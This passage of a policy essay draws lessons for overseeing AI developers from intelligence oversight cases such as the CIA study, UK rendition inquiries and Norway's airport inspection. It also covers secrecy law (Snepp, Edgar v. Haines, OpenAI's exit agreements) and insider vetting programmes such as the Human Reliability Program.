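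The committee still finished its 6,700-page study, and published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014, after eight months of argument over redactions. The summary concluded that the CIA had misled the White House and Congress about how harsh the interrogations were and how much they had achieved. The CIA and most of the committee's Republicans disputed much of this. They also objected that the investigators had interviewed none of the officers involved, which the committee attributed to an ongoing criminal investigation.

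The committee did get most of the facts, years too late to affect the programme. The search did not stop the study, but it showed that an agency that owns the computers its overseers use can read their working files and then try to have them prosecuted over what it finds.

### Britain's detention inquiry

In 2007 the ISC looked into rendition, the transfer of prisoners between countries without legal process, and found no evidence that British agencies had been complicit in the American programme. In June 2018 it published two reports, one covering 2001 to 2010, and reached a very different conclusion.

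By then its staff had read about 40,000 original documents. They counted 232 cases in which British officers supplied questions or intelligence to allies after they knew or suspected that the allies were mistreating a prisoner. In 13 incidents British personnel had witnessed the mistreatment themselves. In 28 cases the agencies had suggested, planned or agreed to rendition operations that others proposed.

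One reason for the change was better access. Before 2013 an agency head could withhold sensitive material, but under the new Act only a minister can. The ISC also knew much better where to look, because former prisoners had sued the government and papers found in Tripoli after the fall of Muammar Gaddafi in 2011 described British help with sending his opponents back to Libya.

The committee then wanted to question the officers who had been on the ground. The files did not show why an officer had kept sending questions to an ally he distrusted, or what he had told London about it. Theresa May's government refused access to officers who had been junior at the time, and allowed more senior officials to speak only under restrictions. Whitehall normally expects senior officials to answer for their departments, and there is a fair case for sparing junior staff who followed orders. But the committee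 decided it could not produce a credible account under the government's terms and ended the inquiry early.

The reports led the government to replace its guidance on intelligence from prisoners held abroad, and the new rules took effect in January 2020, but it refused to hold a judge-led inquiry. The ISC still cannot compel witnesses. In February 2026 an MP asked whether ministers would let the committee summon witnesses and punish anyone in the agencies who misled it. The minister Dan Jarvis replied that the 2013 Act was designed to give the committee the access it needs, according to Parallel Parliament.

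### An inspection at Oslo Airport

In 2014 the EOS Committee criticised Norway's domestic security service, the PST, for obtaining a citizen's travel records from airlines. The service had relied on immigration law, which the committee thought gave it no such power over Norwegians. Three years later the committee searched the service's systems again and found that the practice extended well beyond that one case.

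The EOS Committee's *Special report to the Storting on PST’s unlawful collection and storage* (2019) describes how eight airlines had been routinely sending PST complete passenger lists. The lists covered about a million passengers a year, at least 464,949 of them Norwegian. PST also had its own username and password for the booking system of the airline Norwegian, probably since 2010, and nobody kept a log of what it searched for.

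In December 2017 the service told the committee in writing that its access to the booking system covered only flights to and from Norway. It also said that one employee kept the passenger lists in his file area and that the service deleted them after six months. The committee inspected the service's airport office in March 2018 to check this, giving 48 hours' notice so that somebody would be there.

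Most of what the service had written turned out to be wrong. Its staff could look up anyone by name, including passengers on domestic flights. The lists were in the email accounts of two employees, and some were several years old. The service then wrote that its earlier answer "could be misunderstood" and that it had voluntarily restricted its searches. The committee asked for the ten most recent searches, which showed that the service had not kept to that restriction.

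After the inspection, the service deleted every list from before 2018 and said it would delete the rest twice a month. When the committee wrote to the airline Norwegian in 2019, the company replied that it had never authorised the access. It cut off the service's access and reported the breach to the data protection authority.

The success was incomplete because the committee can criticise a service but cannot give it orders. The service had admitted in 2017 that the law "probably" did not allow the practice, but it later adopted an internal procedure for continuing it. Six airlines were still sending lists when the committee completed its report in November 2019. News in English reported that one MP called the affair "a great scandal". In January 2020, a committee of the Storting, Norway's parliament, sent written questions to the justice minister.

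The inspectors also discovered that they had never checked employees' email accounts and might have missed the whole practice if the lists had been stored only there. They have since asked for access to the email servers and to employees' personal file areas.

Norway's foreign intelligence service may store data about messages crossing the border, such as sender and time, but may store their contents only with a court's permission for specific targets. In December 2024 the EOS Committee asked how the service kept the two apart. In January 2025 the service found that it had been storing email subject lines, which count as content. It switched off one part of the system, found in April that two others contained the same kind of data, and deleted the whole dataset in September. The committee's *Special report from the Parliament Appointed Committee for Intelligence Oversight* (2025) criticised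 the service for acting too slowly.

The head of the service replied that its internal controls had found the problem. That may be so, but the committee asked its question just before the discovery, and it is hard to tell whether the service would have looked otherwise. The service deleted the data without counting the subject lines, so no one can say how many it held. The reply also describes a working arrangement similar to the one in Virginia. The committee's members and staff have their own access cards and use workstations inside the service's premises. They have a legal right to search the service's files there, except for its particularly sensitive information, whereas the Senate's investigators had a disputed understanding with the CIA.

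### Overseers who wanted the programme to succeed

The US Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had better access to secrets than most of the bodies described so far, and critics still regard it as a failure. Congress created it in 1946 to oversee the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran both the nuclear weapons programme and civil nuclear power. The commission had to keep the committee's nine senators and nine representatives "fully and currently informed", a phrase later used in intelligence law. The committee could also send its own bills straight to both chambers, a power no other joint committee had.

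The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy used its influence mostly to expand the nuclear programme. Its chairman, Brien McMahon, pressed President Truman to build the hydrogen bomb, and the committee championed nuclear submarines and pushed the Atomic Energy Commission to build civil reactors faster. The Price–Anderson Act of 1957, named after two committee members, limited how much reactor operators would have to pay after an accident. Few other members of Congress could challenge the committee's judgement because so much of the evidence was secret.

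This was an unusual kind of capture, since the committee was often keener on nuclear power than the agency it supervised, but it affected worried insiders in much the same way as ordinary capture. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, scientists at a laboratory the commission funded, argued that the commission's radiation limits could cause many thousands of extra cancer deaths a year. Chet Holifield, a leading member of the committee, reportedly told Gofman that it had dealt with other people who tried to hurt the programme and would deal with him too, though this account rests on Gofman's later recollection.

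The committee sometimes forced safety information into the open. In 1956 the commission's own advisers wrote a letter doubting the safety of a reactor planned near Detroit. The commission approved construction anyway and kept the letter from the public. Clinton Anderson, who then chaired the committee, protested, and the following year Congress gave the advisers legal status and required publication of their reports. The committee also held public hearings on fallout from bomb tests.

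Congress eventually decided to separate the promotion of atomic energy from its regulation. In 1974 it split the Atomic Energy Commission into a safety regulator and a research agency, and in 1977 it abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Members of an AI oversight body would face a similar conflict of interest if they also advised the developer on how to beat competitors, or had built their careers on the success of the developer's models.

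### The ISC and the Cabinet Office

Overseers can also become dependent for more mundane reasons. The ISC depends on the Cabinet Office because the department employs the committee's staff. In 2025 the committee's chair, Lord Beamish, took the dispute public and accused the government of having "comprehensively dismantled" the promised safeguards. The Record reports that he complained that the agencies' funding had grown by about £3 billion since 2013 while the committee's had not kept pace. Civil Service World's *Security watchdogs take aim at Cabinet Office* reports that the committee had decided to leave the department and had told a minister before the 2024 election what the move would require, but that little seemed to have happened since.

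In July, a notice by the Intelligence and Security Committee (2025) quoted its agreement with the prime minister, which describes the ISC as the only parliamentary committee with regular access to such secret material. If it lacks the staff to examine something, no other committee can do so instead. By December the tone had improved, and the Intelligence and Security Committee's *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025) acknowledged that ministers were trying to find a workable solution. The complaint is not partisan, since Beamish is a Labour peer and his Conservative predecessor, Lewis (2026), told the Commons in *Cabinet Office* that the department's dominant role had also worried the committee in his time.

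In May 2026 an MP asked whether the extra money the Cabinet Office had agreed to for the committee would pay for legal advice on the Mandelson papers from lawyers outside the government. According to Parallel Parliament, the government would not comment on how the committee uses its resources. The question mattered in practice because the committee and the government disagreed about which redactions the Commons had allowed.

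Even with the money, the committee's staff still work for the Cabinet Office. When Cabinet Office officials contact the secretariat about the next batch of Mandelson papers, they will be dealing with their own department's employees. Nobody has shown that the Cabinet Office used its position as employer to alter a finding. The evidence of harm so far concerns work that the committee could not do.

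### Which powers made the difference

Direct access to records has the best evidence behind it. In the Oslo Airport case, we can trace how written questions alone produced a reassuring but wrong answer from the service, which was corrected after an inspection. The ISC's two inquiries into rendition also support direct access. Because the same committee conducted both, differences between countries cannot explain the result, though the lawsuits and the Tripoli papers might explain part of it.

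How much the power to compel witnesses helps is harder to judge from these cases. The ISC had to stop its inquiry because it lacked that power, but the Senate committee had it and still finished its largest inquiry without interviewing the CIA officers concerned. A body that could question an evaluator as well as read her results would probably learn why a warning was not passed on.

The power to act on a finding mattered more than the inspectors' success might suggest. The airline Norwegian closed its booking system to the security service because it controlled the password, but the service kept accepting lists from other companies after years of criticism. An oversight body inside an AI developer could search every log and still achieve little if it had no authority to suspend someone's access and nobody outside the company to report to.

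These few cases from three countries don't amount to a test, since they are known because somebody eventually found out and published. They leave out failures that stayed secret and successes in which an agency quietly dropped a plan because it expected an inspection. Norway's services are also far smaller than America's, so seven part-time inspectors can cover much more of their work. The Oslo case shows that an inspection can catch a false answer, but nobody knows how many false answers the inspectors have missed.

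## Duties of secrecy and conduct for staff and former staff

Engineers who leave an AI developer keep knowledge in their heads, which inspectors cannot find by searching the developer's servers. Governments protect what their own staff know by giving them legal duties that continue after the job ends. Duties of secrecy cover what a person may disclose, and duties of conduct cover matters such as which employers they may join. An AI developer has to create most of these duties by contract, so it has less power over former staff than a government has, but it is not bound by the constitutional limits on government censorship.

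### Lifelong secrecy in Britain and Canada

A British intelligence officer's duty of secrecy comes from an Act of Parliament. According to an Oxford University Press supplement to a law textbook for journalists, many public servants sign a form about official secrets when they start work, but they are only acknowledging obligations they already have by law.

Under the *Official Secrets Act 1989*, intelligence officers, like members of Britain's oversight committee, can be prosecuted for a leak even if it does no harm. For other public servants and government contractors, prosecutors must show that a disclosure did damage or was likely to. Both duties last indefinitely. Someone outside the services who receives a minister's notice must keep secret whatever they learned while it was in force, even after it lapses.

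Some of the Act's smaller provisions would suit an AI developer. An intelligence officer who passes off made-up information as a real secret commits the same offence as one who discloses a real one. It is also an offence to disclose information that someone could use to gain access to protected material, which would cover a password. A public servant who fails to take reasonable care of a secret document can go to prison for up to three months. Most prosecutions need the Attorney General's consent, so an embarrassed agency cannot start one by itself.

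Canada's *Foreign Interference and Security of Information Act* (1985) defines a category of "persons permanently bound to secrecy", which includes current and former staff of listed security bodies and members of the committees that oversee them. The head of a department can add other people by written notice if their work gives them access to "special operational information" and national security requires it. This information includes the identities of confidential sources, plans for military operations, and the methods the government uses to collect intelligence secretly, along with the weaknesses of those methods.

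A person in this category who intentionally discloses such information without authority faces up to 14 years in prison. If the information is false, the maximum is five years less a day. A defendant can avoid conviction by proving that they acted in the public interest to expose a crime by someone working for the government, but normally only if they first raised it with their department and then with the intelligence review agency. Britain's Act has no such defence.

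The Canadian duty lasts for life, but it covers only information that the government "is taking measures to safeguard", so a former officer may discuss a programme once the government has stopped protecting its details. An AI developer could likewise impose a lifelong duty and shorten the list of protected information over time.

### Snepp v. United States

American criminal law covers only certain kinds of disclosure, so the CIA also relies on contracts. The leading case concerns Frank Snepp, who joined the agency in 1968 and later served in South Vietnam. In 1977 he published *Decent Interval*, a book about the agency's work there that criticised its handling of the fall of Saigon.

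According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Snepp v. United States* (1980), Snepp promised when he joined the CIA not to disclose classified information without authority, and not to publish anything about the agency, during or after his employment, without its approval. He made much the same commitment when he left in 1976. The trial judge found that he had misled officials into thinking he would submit his book manuscript for approval.

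For the purposes of the case, the government conceded that the book contained no classified information. The dispute was therefore about the second promise, to let the agency review his writing before publication. The trial judge ordered Snepp to submit his future writing for review. The judge also placed his profits from the book in a constructive trust, which meant that the money legally belonged to the government and he had to hand it over. He had already received about $60,000 in advances.

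An appeals court upheld the order about future writing but removed the trust, because it thought Snepp had a constitutional right to publish unclassified material. The government could then recover only token damages, and perhaps punitive damages if a jury found he had deceived the agency. In February 1980 the Supreme Court restored the trust by six votes to three, without hearing oral argument.

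The majority's main reason was that a former officer cannot safely judge alone what would do harm. The CIA has a broader view and may know that a harmless-looking detail would expose a source. Its director, Stansfield Turner, had testified that some sources had stopped working with the agency and that foreign intelligence services were complaining.

The majority chose the remedy on practical grounds. Nobody can quantify the damage such a book does, and a trial over punitive damages might force the agency to reveal more secrets to win. Taking the profits avoids both problems. In the court's words, it makes the author "disgorge the benefits of his faithlessness", and it takes nothing more than those benefits.

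Justice John Paul Stevens dissented. He pointed out that neither of Snepp's agreements mentioned this remedy, and that the CIA would have had to clear the book exactly as it stood, so Snepp's profits did not come from skipping the review. Stevens also worried that an agency with the power to review a critical book could delay it, or persuade the author to soften passages that contained no secrets. The majority replied that the CIA could not ban a passage on its own. If the agency and the author disagreed, the agency would have to ask a court to stop publication.

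For an AI developer, the most important part of the dissent is its comparison with private employment. Courts enforce a promise not to compete with a former employer only if it is reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate interest that the public interest does not outweigh, and if it lasts no longer than necessary. Stevens wanted to apply the same test to Snepp's agreement, and noted that most such promises would fail it without a time limit. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the comparison because the CIA's director had made the contract under a statutory obligation to protect intelligence sources.

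A private company cannot point to such an obligation, so judges would probably hold its contracts to something close to the test Stevens proposed. They would be unlikely to enforce a clause that required former staff to submit everything they ever wrote about AI, but much more likely to enforce one that covered only biological test results and set a deadline for the company's answer.

Taking the profits also deters only people who expect to make any. Someone who posts a dangerous result online for free, or reveals it in a job interview, has no profits to take.

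The CIA has continued to rely on *Snepp*. A former officer writing as Ishmael Jones later published a book without approval. The defence argued that he had spent 18 months in the review process, and six months on an appeal that should have taken one month under the government's rules. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the judge thought *Snepp* controlled the case and ruled for the agency.

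### Edgar v. Haines

In 2019 five former public servants challenged the review rules at the CIA, the National Security Agency, the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies. They argued that the rules covered far too much writing, gave reviewers too much discretion and set no firm deadlines. A federal appeals court ruled against them in June 2021.

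Niemeyer (2021), in *Edgar v. Haines*, compared prepublication review to a funnel. Former staff must submit a wide range of writing, sometimes including fiction, but reviewers may remove only a narrow range of material. The CIA's regulation requires its reviewers to look only for classified information. The CIA aims to finish within 30 days and the National Security Agency within 25, though long manuscripts can take longer.

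The plaintiffs described a much slower process. Melvin Goodman, a former CIA officer who had submitted nine books, said that reviews usually took less than two months but that the review of his latest book, *Whistleblower at the CIA*, took eleven. Richard Immerman appealed against the cuts to his history of the agency and was eventually able to publish about 80% of what the reviewers had first removed. Timothy Edgar accepted the cuts to his book because he wanted it out on time and hoped to stay on good terms with the reviewers.

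Mark Fallon, a former naval investigator, wrote a manuscript about the Bush administration's use of torture. The ACLU's *Edgar v. Haines* page says the government held it for months and returned it with 113 redactions, many of them covering information that was already public. He and Goodman suspected that officials wanted to avoid embarrassment.

Niemeyer accepted that the rules discouraged people from writing, which was enough to let the plaintiffs sue. But the plaintiffs had signed their agreements voluntarily, and *Snepp* required only that the restrictions be reasonable. Former staff have to submit a lot of their writing for review because the review is meant to catch secrets they might reveal by accident. Even a fact already in the newspapers can be sensitive, since a former official who repeats it appears to confirm it.

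The judge acknowledged that a slow review could delay speech "to a time when its only relevance was to historians". But the plaintiffs had challenged the rules in general, so a few late manuscripts did not make every review unlawful. The court never decided whether eleven months was too long for Goodman's book. The ruling therefore supports a system with target dates and an internal appeal, but it is little evidence that the agencies run that system well.

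On 23 May 2022 the Supreme Court refused the plaintiffs' request to take the case, according to the Knight Institute's *Edgar v. Haines* page. The institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, had brought the lawsuit with the American Civil Liberties Union. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Edgar v. Ratcliffe* page describes the argument that *Snepp* should not govern today's "sprawling" system. That argument is fair, because the justices in 1980 approved one agency's agreement with an officer who knew its sources, and the government now uses the ruling to defend rules for several agencies and large numbers of people.

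The government has since narrowed what people must submit. A July 2024 directive set a common standard for the intelligence agencies. Under ODNI's *Clarification of Requirement Included in Intelligence Community Directive 711, Prepublication Reviews*, for example, writing needs no review if it relies on an unclassified official statement and adds nothing to it. The law website Just Security called the new standard a major improvement and considered it close to a proposal by the law professors Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway to require review only of writing that "might reasonably contain or be derived from classified information."

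AI developers would find this kind of review useful because their staff write papers and give talks. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), lists conference presentations among the ways employees accidentally give away valuable methods. It also lists casual conversation, which no reviewer can check in advance.

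A company that adopts prepublication review should start with the narrower standard and let authors publish if they get no answer within, say, 30 days. Someone outside management should hear appeals, since Immerman's experience suggests that a first reviewer removes far more than necessary. His is only one book, but reviewers have a reason to be overly cautious, because they get blamed when a secret slips through and hardly ever for cutting too much.

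### Working for a foreign government

Former officers can sell the skills they learned without disclosing any secret documents. Reuters reported in January 2019 that more than a dozen former American intelligence operatives had worked on Project Raven, a hacking programme for the United Arab Emirates. Its targets included human rights activists, journalists and some Americans.

In September 2021, three men who had worked for the UAE settled with American prosecutors over charges of computer hacking and unlicensed export of military services. They agreed to pay about $1.7 million between them and accepted a lifetime ban on holding a US security clearance, and the prosecutors agreed to drop the charges if they complied. At the time, no law generally barred former intelligence officers from working for a foreign government.

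In March 2022, the US Congress barred people leaving designated intelligence posts from working on security or military matters for a foreign government, or a company it controls, for 30 months. If they take such work later, they must report it when they accept it and at least once a year afterwards. An amendment that December made the ban permanent for six countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Director of National Intelligence can grant waivers, and deliberate violations carry up to five years in prison.

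Australia passed a law to safeguard military secrets in 2024, after reports that China was recruiting former Western military pilots as instructors. Former defence staff now need the government's authorisation before they work for a foreign military or government, unless they are in an exempt group. Other Australian citizens and permanent residents also need it before they train a foreign military in tactics or in the use of controlled equipment. Working without authorisation carries up to 20 years in prison. The main exemption is for work with close allies, including the United States and Britain.

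| Law | Who needs permission | How long | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | People leaving designated intelligence posts, for security work for any foreign government | 30 months; permanent for six countries | 5 years in prison |
| Australia, 2024 | Former defence staff, for most foreign government work; other citizens and residents, for military training | No single period; ministers can exempt groups | 20 years in prison |

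The Australian approach seems better suited to AI because it covers training others as well as employment. A former evaluator who gives a foreign agency a week of private lessons on getting past a model's safeguards could do as much harm as one who joins its staff. The Australian approach also lets officials approve harmless jobs immediately, whereas a fixed ban applies equally to a cryptographer and a payroll manager in the same kind of post unless someone applies for a waiver.

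Neither law covers staff of AI companies as such. Someone who leaves a company's biological testing team for a foreign ministry might break export rules or steal trade secrets, but Congress has not required them to get permission before taking the job.

### Britain's job-approval committee

For fifty years from 1975, Britain's Advisory Committee on Business Appointments examined the jobs former officials wanted to take. Former ministers and the most senior civil servants had to consult it about any new job in the two years after they left office. It could recommend a waiting period or conditions, such as a ban on lobbying the government, and it published its advice once the person took up the job.

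The committee could not punish anyone who ignored it. Boris Johnson left the Foreign Office in July 2018 and signed a contract for a newspaper column within days, before the committee gave its advice. The committee called this unacceptable. In June 2023, by then a former prime minister, he told the committee about his new *Daily Mail* column roughly half an hour before the newspaper announced it. The committee called this a clear breach of the rules, but he kept the job.

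Eric Pickles, the Conservative peer who then chaired the committee, had complained for years that the rules were out of date and carried no sanctions. The government closed the committee in October 2025. It moved the work on ministers to the prime minister's adviser on ministerial standards and the work on civil servants to the Civil Service Commission. It also said former ministers who seriously broke the rules would have to return their severance pay.

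Publicity may well have been enough for officials who cared about their reputation with the committee or hoped for another public post. We can't tell how many kept to their conditions, because the committee couldn't check. The new penalty gives former ministers a financial reason to comply, although a severance payment is small compared with the salary some can earn outside politics.

An oversight body at an AI developer would have the same difficulty with people who have left. It could not dismiss them, and its rules would not have the force of criminal law. However, AI companies often pay staff partly in shares that cannot be sold for years, and a contract could let the oversight body withhold part of that payment from someone who took files or hid a job with a foreign government.

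### What a company can require by contract

Almost everyone who joins a technology company signs a confidentiality agreement. If they break it, the company can sue for damages or ask a court to order them to stop. Companies also set rules of conduct for staff. According to Mint, OpenAI tells staff in training sessions not to wear the company's logo outside the office, and describes a spy who befriends an employee at a playground while their children play. Anthropic and Google also warn staff about approaches by strangers.

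Trade-secret law gives companies some protection even without a contract. In the United States, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Stealing one can bring up to ten years in prison. Mint reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has sued an engineer who went to OpenAI, claiming that he took confidential material.

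The legal definition of a trade secret fits a new training method well, because a competitor would pay for it, but it fits some dangerous test results poorly. For example, an evaluator might know a series of questions that gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen more infectious, and a court might doubt that this knowledge gives the company any commercial advantage. A developer would therefore be safer listing such results separately in its contracts than assuming that trade-secret law covers them.

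The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives staff immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. An employer that does not mention this immunity in an employee's confidentiality agreement loses the right to extra damages and legal fees if it later sues that employee. The immunity does not cover disclosures to the press or reports of a danger that breaks no law.

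California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has refused to enforce most non-compete clauses since 1872. Since January 2024 the ban has applied regardless of where the employee signed the contract, and an employer breaks the law by including such a clause. Californian courts also reject the argument that people should be kept out of a new job because they will inevitably use what they remember from the old one. An evaluator can therefore leave one developer and immediately start work at its closest competitor.

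A Californian statute voids, with few exceptions, any contract that stops a person from practising a lawful profession. Economists often credit this rule with part of Silicon Valley's success, since it lets people and ideas move to wherever they are most useful. It also protects anyone who wants to leave a developer they consider reckless. But it would probably also void a contract that banned former staff from working for a foreign government, so only legislation could reliably impose such a ban.

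Paid notice is the usual alternative. The employee resigns but stays on the payroll for some months, without access to the company's systems, and cannot start another job during that time. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used paid restrictions of up to a year for some staff in Britain, where courts will enforce reasonable limits. In California, this works only while the employee prefers to keep the salary rather than start the new job.

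A year off can make technical knowledge much less valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite evidence that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate still held, the field would need only about a third as much computing power for the same result when a researcher returned after a year, and about an eighth after two years. Competitors would have found many of the same savings on their own. But a method of getting a model to help with a pathogen would work just as well after a year if nobody had fixed the weakness.

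### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned, which for many were worth far more than their salary.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left without signing. He said he had expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Documents Vox published the following week indicated that the company had given some people only seven days to sign and had resisted when they asked for more time to find a lawyer.

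OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then reported that his signature was on company documents from 2023 that allowed the company to do so. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the promise not to criticise it. The exceptions were people whom OpenAI had also promised not to criticise.

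In July 2024 an Anthropic co-founder acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had contained terms similar to OpenAI's, and said the company would not enforce them against people who wanted to raise safety concerns.

These terms went further than the CIA's because they restricted criticism as well as disclosure. A former CIA officer may write that the agency is badly run once reviewers have confirmed that the book contains no classified information. Under OpenAI's agreement, a former employee who revealed no secrets could still lose a great deal of money for saying that the company was careless about safety. A government that required its staff to promise not to criticize it would probably lose in court under the First Amendment, but the amendment does not restrict private employers.

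OpenAI dropped the terms because of bad publicity, without a court ruling or an order from a regulator. Another developer could still write similar terms, and staff who had just seen a colleague lose money would have good reason to keep quiet about them.

The episode also shows a risk in withholding shares from people who break the rules, since OpenAI had the same kind of financial hold over its staff and used it to prevent criticism. A deferred payment would be safe only if the contract listed the few acts that could forfeit it, such as keeping files, and if someone other than the company decided whether the person had committed one. Staff should also see the terms before they accept the job. The agreement Snepp signed on leaving the CIA largely repeated what he had promised eight years earlier, but a new restriction introduced on someone's last day, with earned money at stake, is much harder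 to call voluntary.

### Which duties to copy, and when they should end

The table sets the state duties beside what an American company could achieve by contract. The end dates are suggestions.

| State duty | By contract? | What needs a statute | When it should end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep secrets after leaving | Yes, if the contract defines them narrowly | Prison for disclosing a dangerous result that is not a trade secret | When the particular information is no longer sensitive |
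| Return documents and devices | Yes | A specific crime of keeping or neglecting them | Never |
| Submit writing for review | Yes, for listed subjects and with a deadline | A duty on people who never signed anything | After two years, except for dangerous test results |
| Report approaches by foreign governments | Yes, during employment | A penalty for failing to report after leaving | Two or three years after leaving |
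| Get permission to work for a foreign government | Probably not in California | The permit system and its penalties | After about 30 months, or longer for hostile states |
| Wait before taking a related job | Only through paid notice in California | A compulsory waiting period | After a year at most |

Companies can therefore copy most of the secrecy duties but few of the restrictions on later work. I would not want legislators to fill every gap. A criminal law as broad as Britain's, applied to private companies, would let a developer threaten former staff with prison for disclosing things that merely embarrass it. A permit system for work with foreign governments would be easier to justify, because it would affect fewer people and leave them free to criticise their old employer.

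How long information stays secret should depend on what kind it is. Most training methods could stop being secret after two or three years, or sooner if someone else publishes them. A method for bypassing a model's safeguards stays sensitive as long as any model in use has the same weakness, and anyone who has copied the model's weights can keep using the vulnerable version indefinitely. Instructions that would help someone make a biological weapon may stay dangerous for decades.

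A sensible test for keeping a category of information confidential is whether disclosing it would still give anyone an ability they could not get from public sources. Someone has to apply this test to each category every year or two. The company should not do it, because the people who would have to explain its most embarrassing test results will tend to see them as sensitive. An oversight body with access to the results could take items off the confidential list and tell former staff what they are now free to discuss.

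## Deciding who may have access

Contracts and criminal penalties mostly take effect after someone has given a secret away. A company can prevent some of the harm by limiting who gets access to dangerous material and screening those people first.

### Matching the check to the access

US government agencies grade jobs by how much damage the holder could do and investigate applicants for the most sensitive jobs more thoroughly. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, Just Security, July 2026) proposes that AI developers do the same. For most staff, a company would check only their immigration status and whether they appear on government lists of restricted people. It would also review the foreign contacts of anyone who queries unreleased models or runs tests involving cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The few who could move model weights or disable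 a model's safeguards would get the strictest scrutiny.

The review of foreign contacts comes from US arms-export rules, which let some foreign companies share controlled technical data with staff of other nationalities after screening them for "substantive contacts" with certain countries. Such contacts include regular travel to those countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. For the top group, Khawam and Schnabel suggest adapting the federal security-clearance guidelines, which cover foreign influence and financial vulnerability. They would add a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting for as long as the person has access.

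Khawam and Schnabel wrote about foreign staff, but an American with large gambling debts could also sell model weights, so it makes sense to apply the tiers to everyone, as the table does. The table's last column is a suggestion.

| Access | Typical insiders | Check beforehand | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company systems | Most office and product staff | Immigration status and restricted-party lists | When the job changes |
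| Unreleased models and dangerous-capability evaluations | Evaluators, outside assessors | Foreign contacts, travel and business ties | Every year |
| Weights, safeguards, and the power to grant access | Security administrators, a few engineers, executives | Detailed questionnaire, finances and foreign influence | Continuously, with a full review every year |

Executives belong in the top tier even if they never open a weights file. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a good test for this in the Code of Federal Regulations. It requires its highest clearance for any job whose holder could steal nuclear material or commit dangerous sabotage alone, with an uncleared helper, or by directing or coercing someone else. The rule therefore covers managers who can give orders to the guards or change security procedures.

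### The Human Reliability Program

The best working precedent for the top tier is the US Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program (HRP), which covers people who work with nuclear weapons and the material for making them. The Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* (2002) proposed merging two older programmes to create it, and it began in 2004. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program*, the government amended the rules around the start of July 2026. Some details below may have changed, because they come from earlier versions.

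Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Designation of HRP positions*, people need certification if they handle nuclear explosives or large quantities of weapons-usable material. They also need it if they know about weaknesses in the systems that protect the explosives or material in transit. An evaluator who knows how to get past a model's safeguards is in a similar position.

The process has seven steps.

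1. The candidate obtains a Q clearance, the department's highest, after a full background investigation.
2. A supervisor, a doctor, a psychologist, a manager and a security official each review the candidate. The employer must first give the doctor and psychologist an analysis of what the job involves, as the Code of Federal Regulations requires.
3. A certifying official decides whether to approve the person for the job.
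4. The reviews take place again every year, with unannounced drug and alcohol tests in between. Certified staff must also immediately report any physical or mental condition that requires medication or treatment, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical assessment*.
5. If a supervisor has a concern, he can remove the person from these duties at once. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Supervisory review* requires him to block all access to the areas where the material is, even with an escort, and to notify the programme's management official within 24 hours.
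6. The certifying official reinstates the person, orders a step such as medical treatment, or recommends that the site's manager revoke the certification. The Code of Federal Regulations requires written reasons for reinstating someone or recommending revocation.
7. A person who loses certification can ask the manager to reconsider or request a hearing before an administrative judge. In 2018 the Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* (2018) clarified these stages and specified what the person has to prove.

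The procedure lets a supervisor act on a suspicion within minutes but leaves the lasting decision to someone else, who has to explain it. An AI developer could copy this directly. The medical checks would be harder, because American disability law limits the health questions a private employer can ask. They may also discourage employees from seeing a doctor, because an employee who reports depression risks losing their job.

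Before adding a job to the programme, the department must also consider whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make certification unnecessary. If so, the Code of Federal Regulations requires it to adopt them where practicable. Google would have done well to follow the same rule, because thousands of its employees could open the files that Linwei Ding took. Closing the files to most of them would have been much cheaper than vetting them all.

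### How well vetting detects risk

There is no good estimate of how many dangerous people such programmes stop, because nobody can tell what the people removed would have done. In the late 1970s the US armed forces had more than 100,000 people in a similar programme for nuclear weapons, and commanders removed about 5,000 of them a year. Drug abuse was one of the most common reasons. Probably very few of those removed would have stolen or sabotaged a weapon.

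Dangerous insiders are also so rare that even a fairly accurate test will mostly flag innocent people. In 2003 the National Research Council reviewed lie-detector tests for the Department of Energy and considered an example of 10,000 employees, ten of whom are spies. If the test were sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 innocent people would also fail. If the examiners set the threshold so that only about 40 people failed, eight of the spies would pass.

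Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two lie-detector tests while he was selling secrets to the Soviet Union. He joined the agency in 1962 and did not start spying until 1985, so even perfect vetting when he was hired would not have caught him. Later checks had more evidence available, including his cash purchase of a house for more than half a million dollars, but the CIA took years to investigate where the money came from.

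The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist, posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before prosecutors could charge him, and some scientists still doubt the case against him. In 2011 a panel of psychiatrists and other experts reviewed his medical records. It concluded that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him from working with anthrax, and that the Army could have discovered that history before the attacks but didn't look for it.

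In 2009 a US government advisory board on biosecurity recommended against a national reliability programme for people who work with dangerous pathogens. It thought the evidence that such programmes work was too weak to justify the burden on laboratories.

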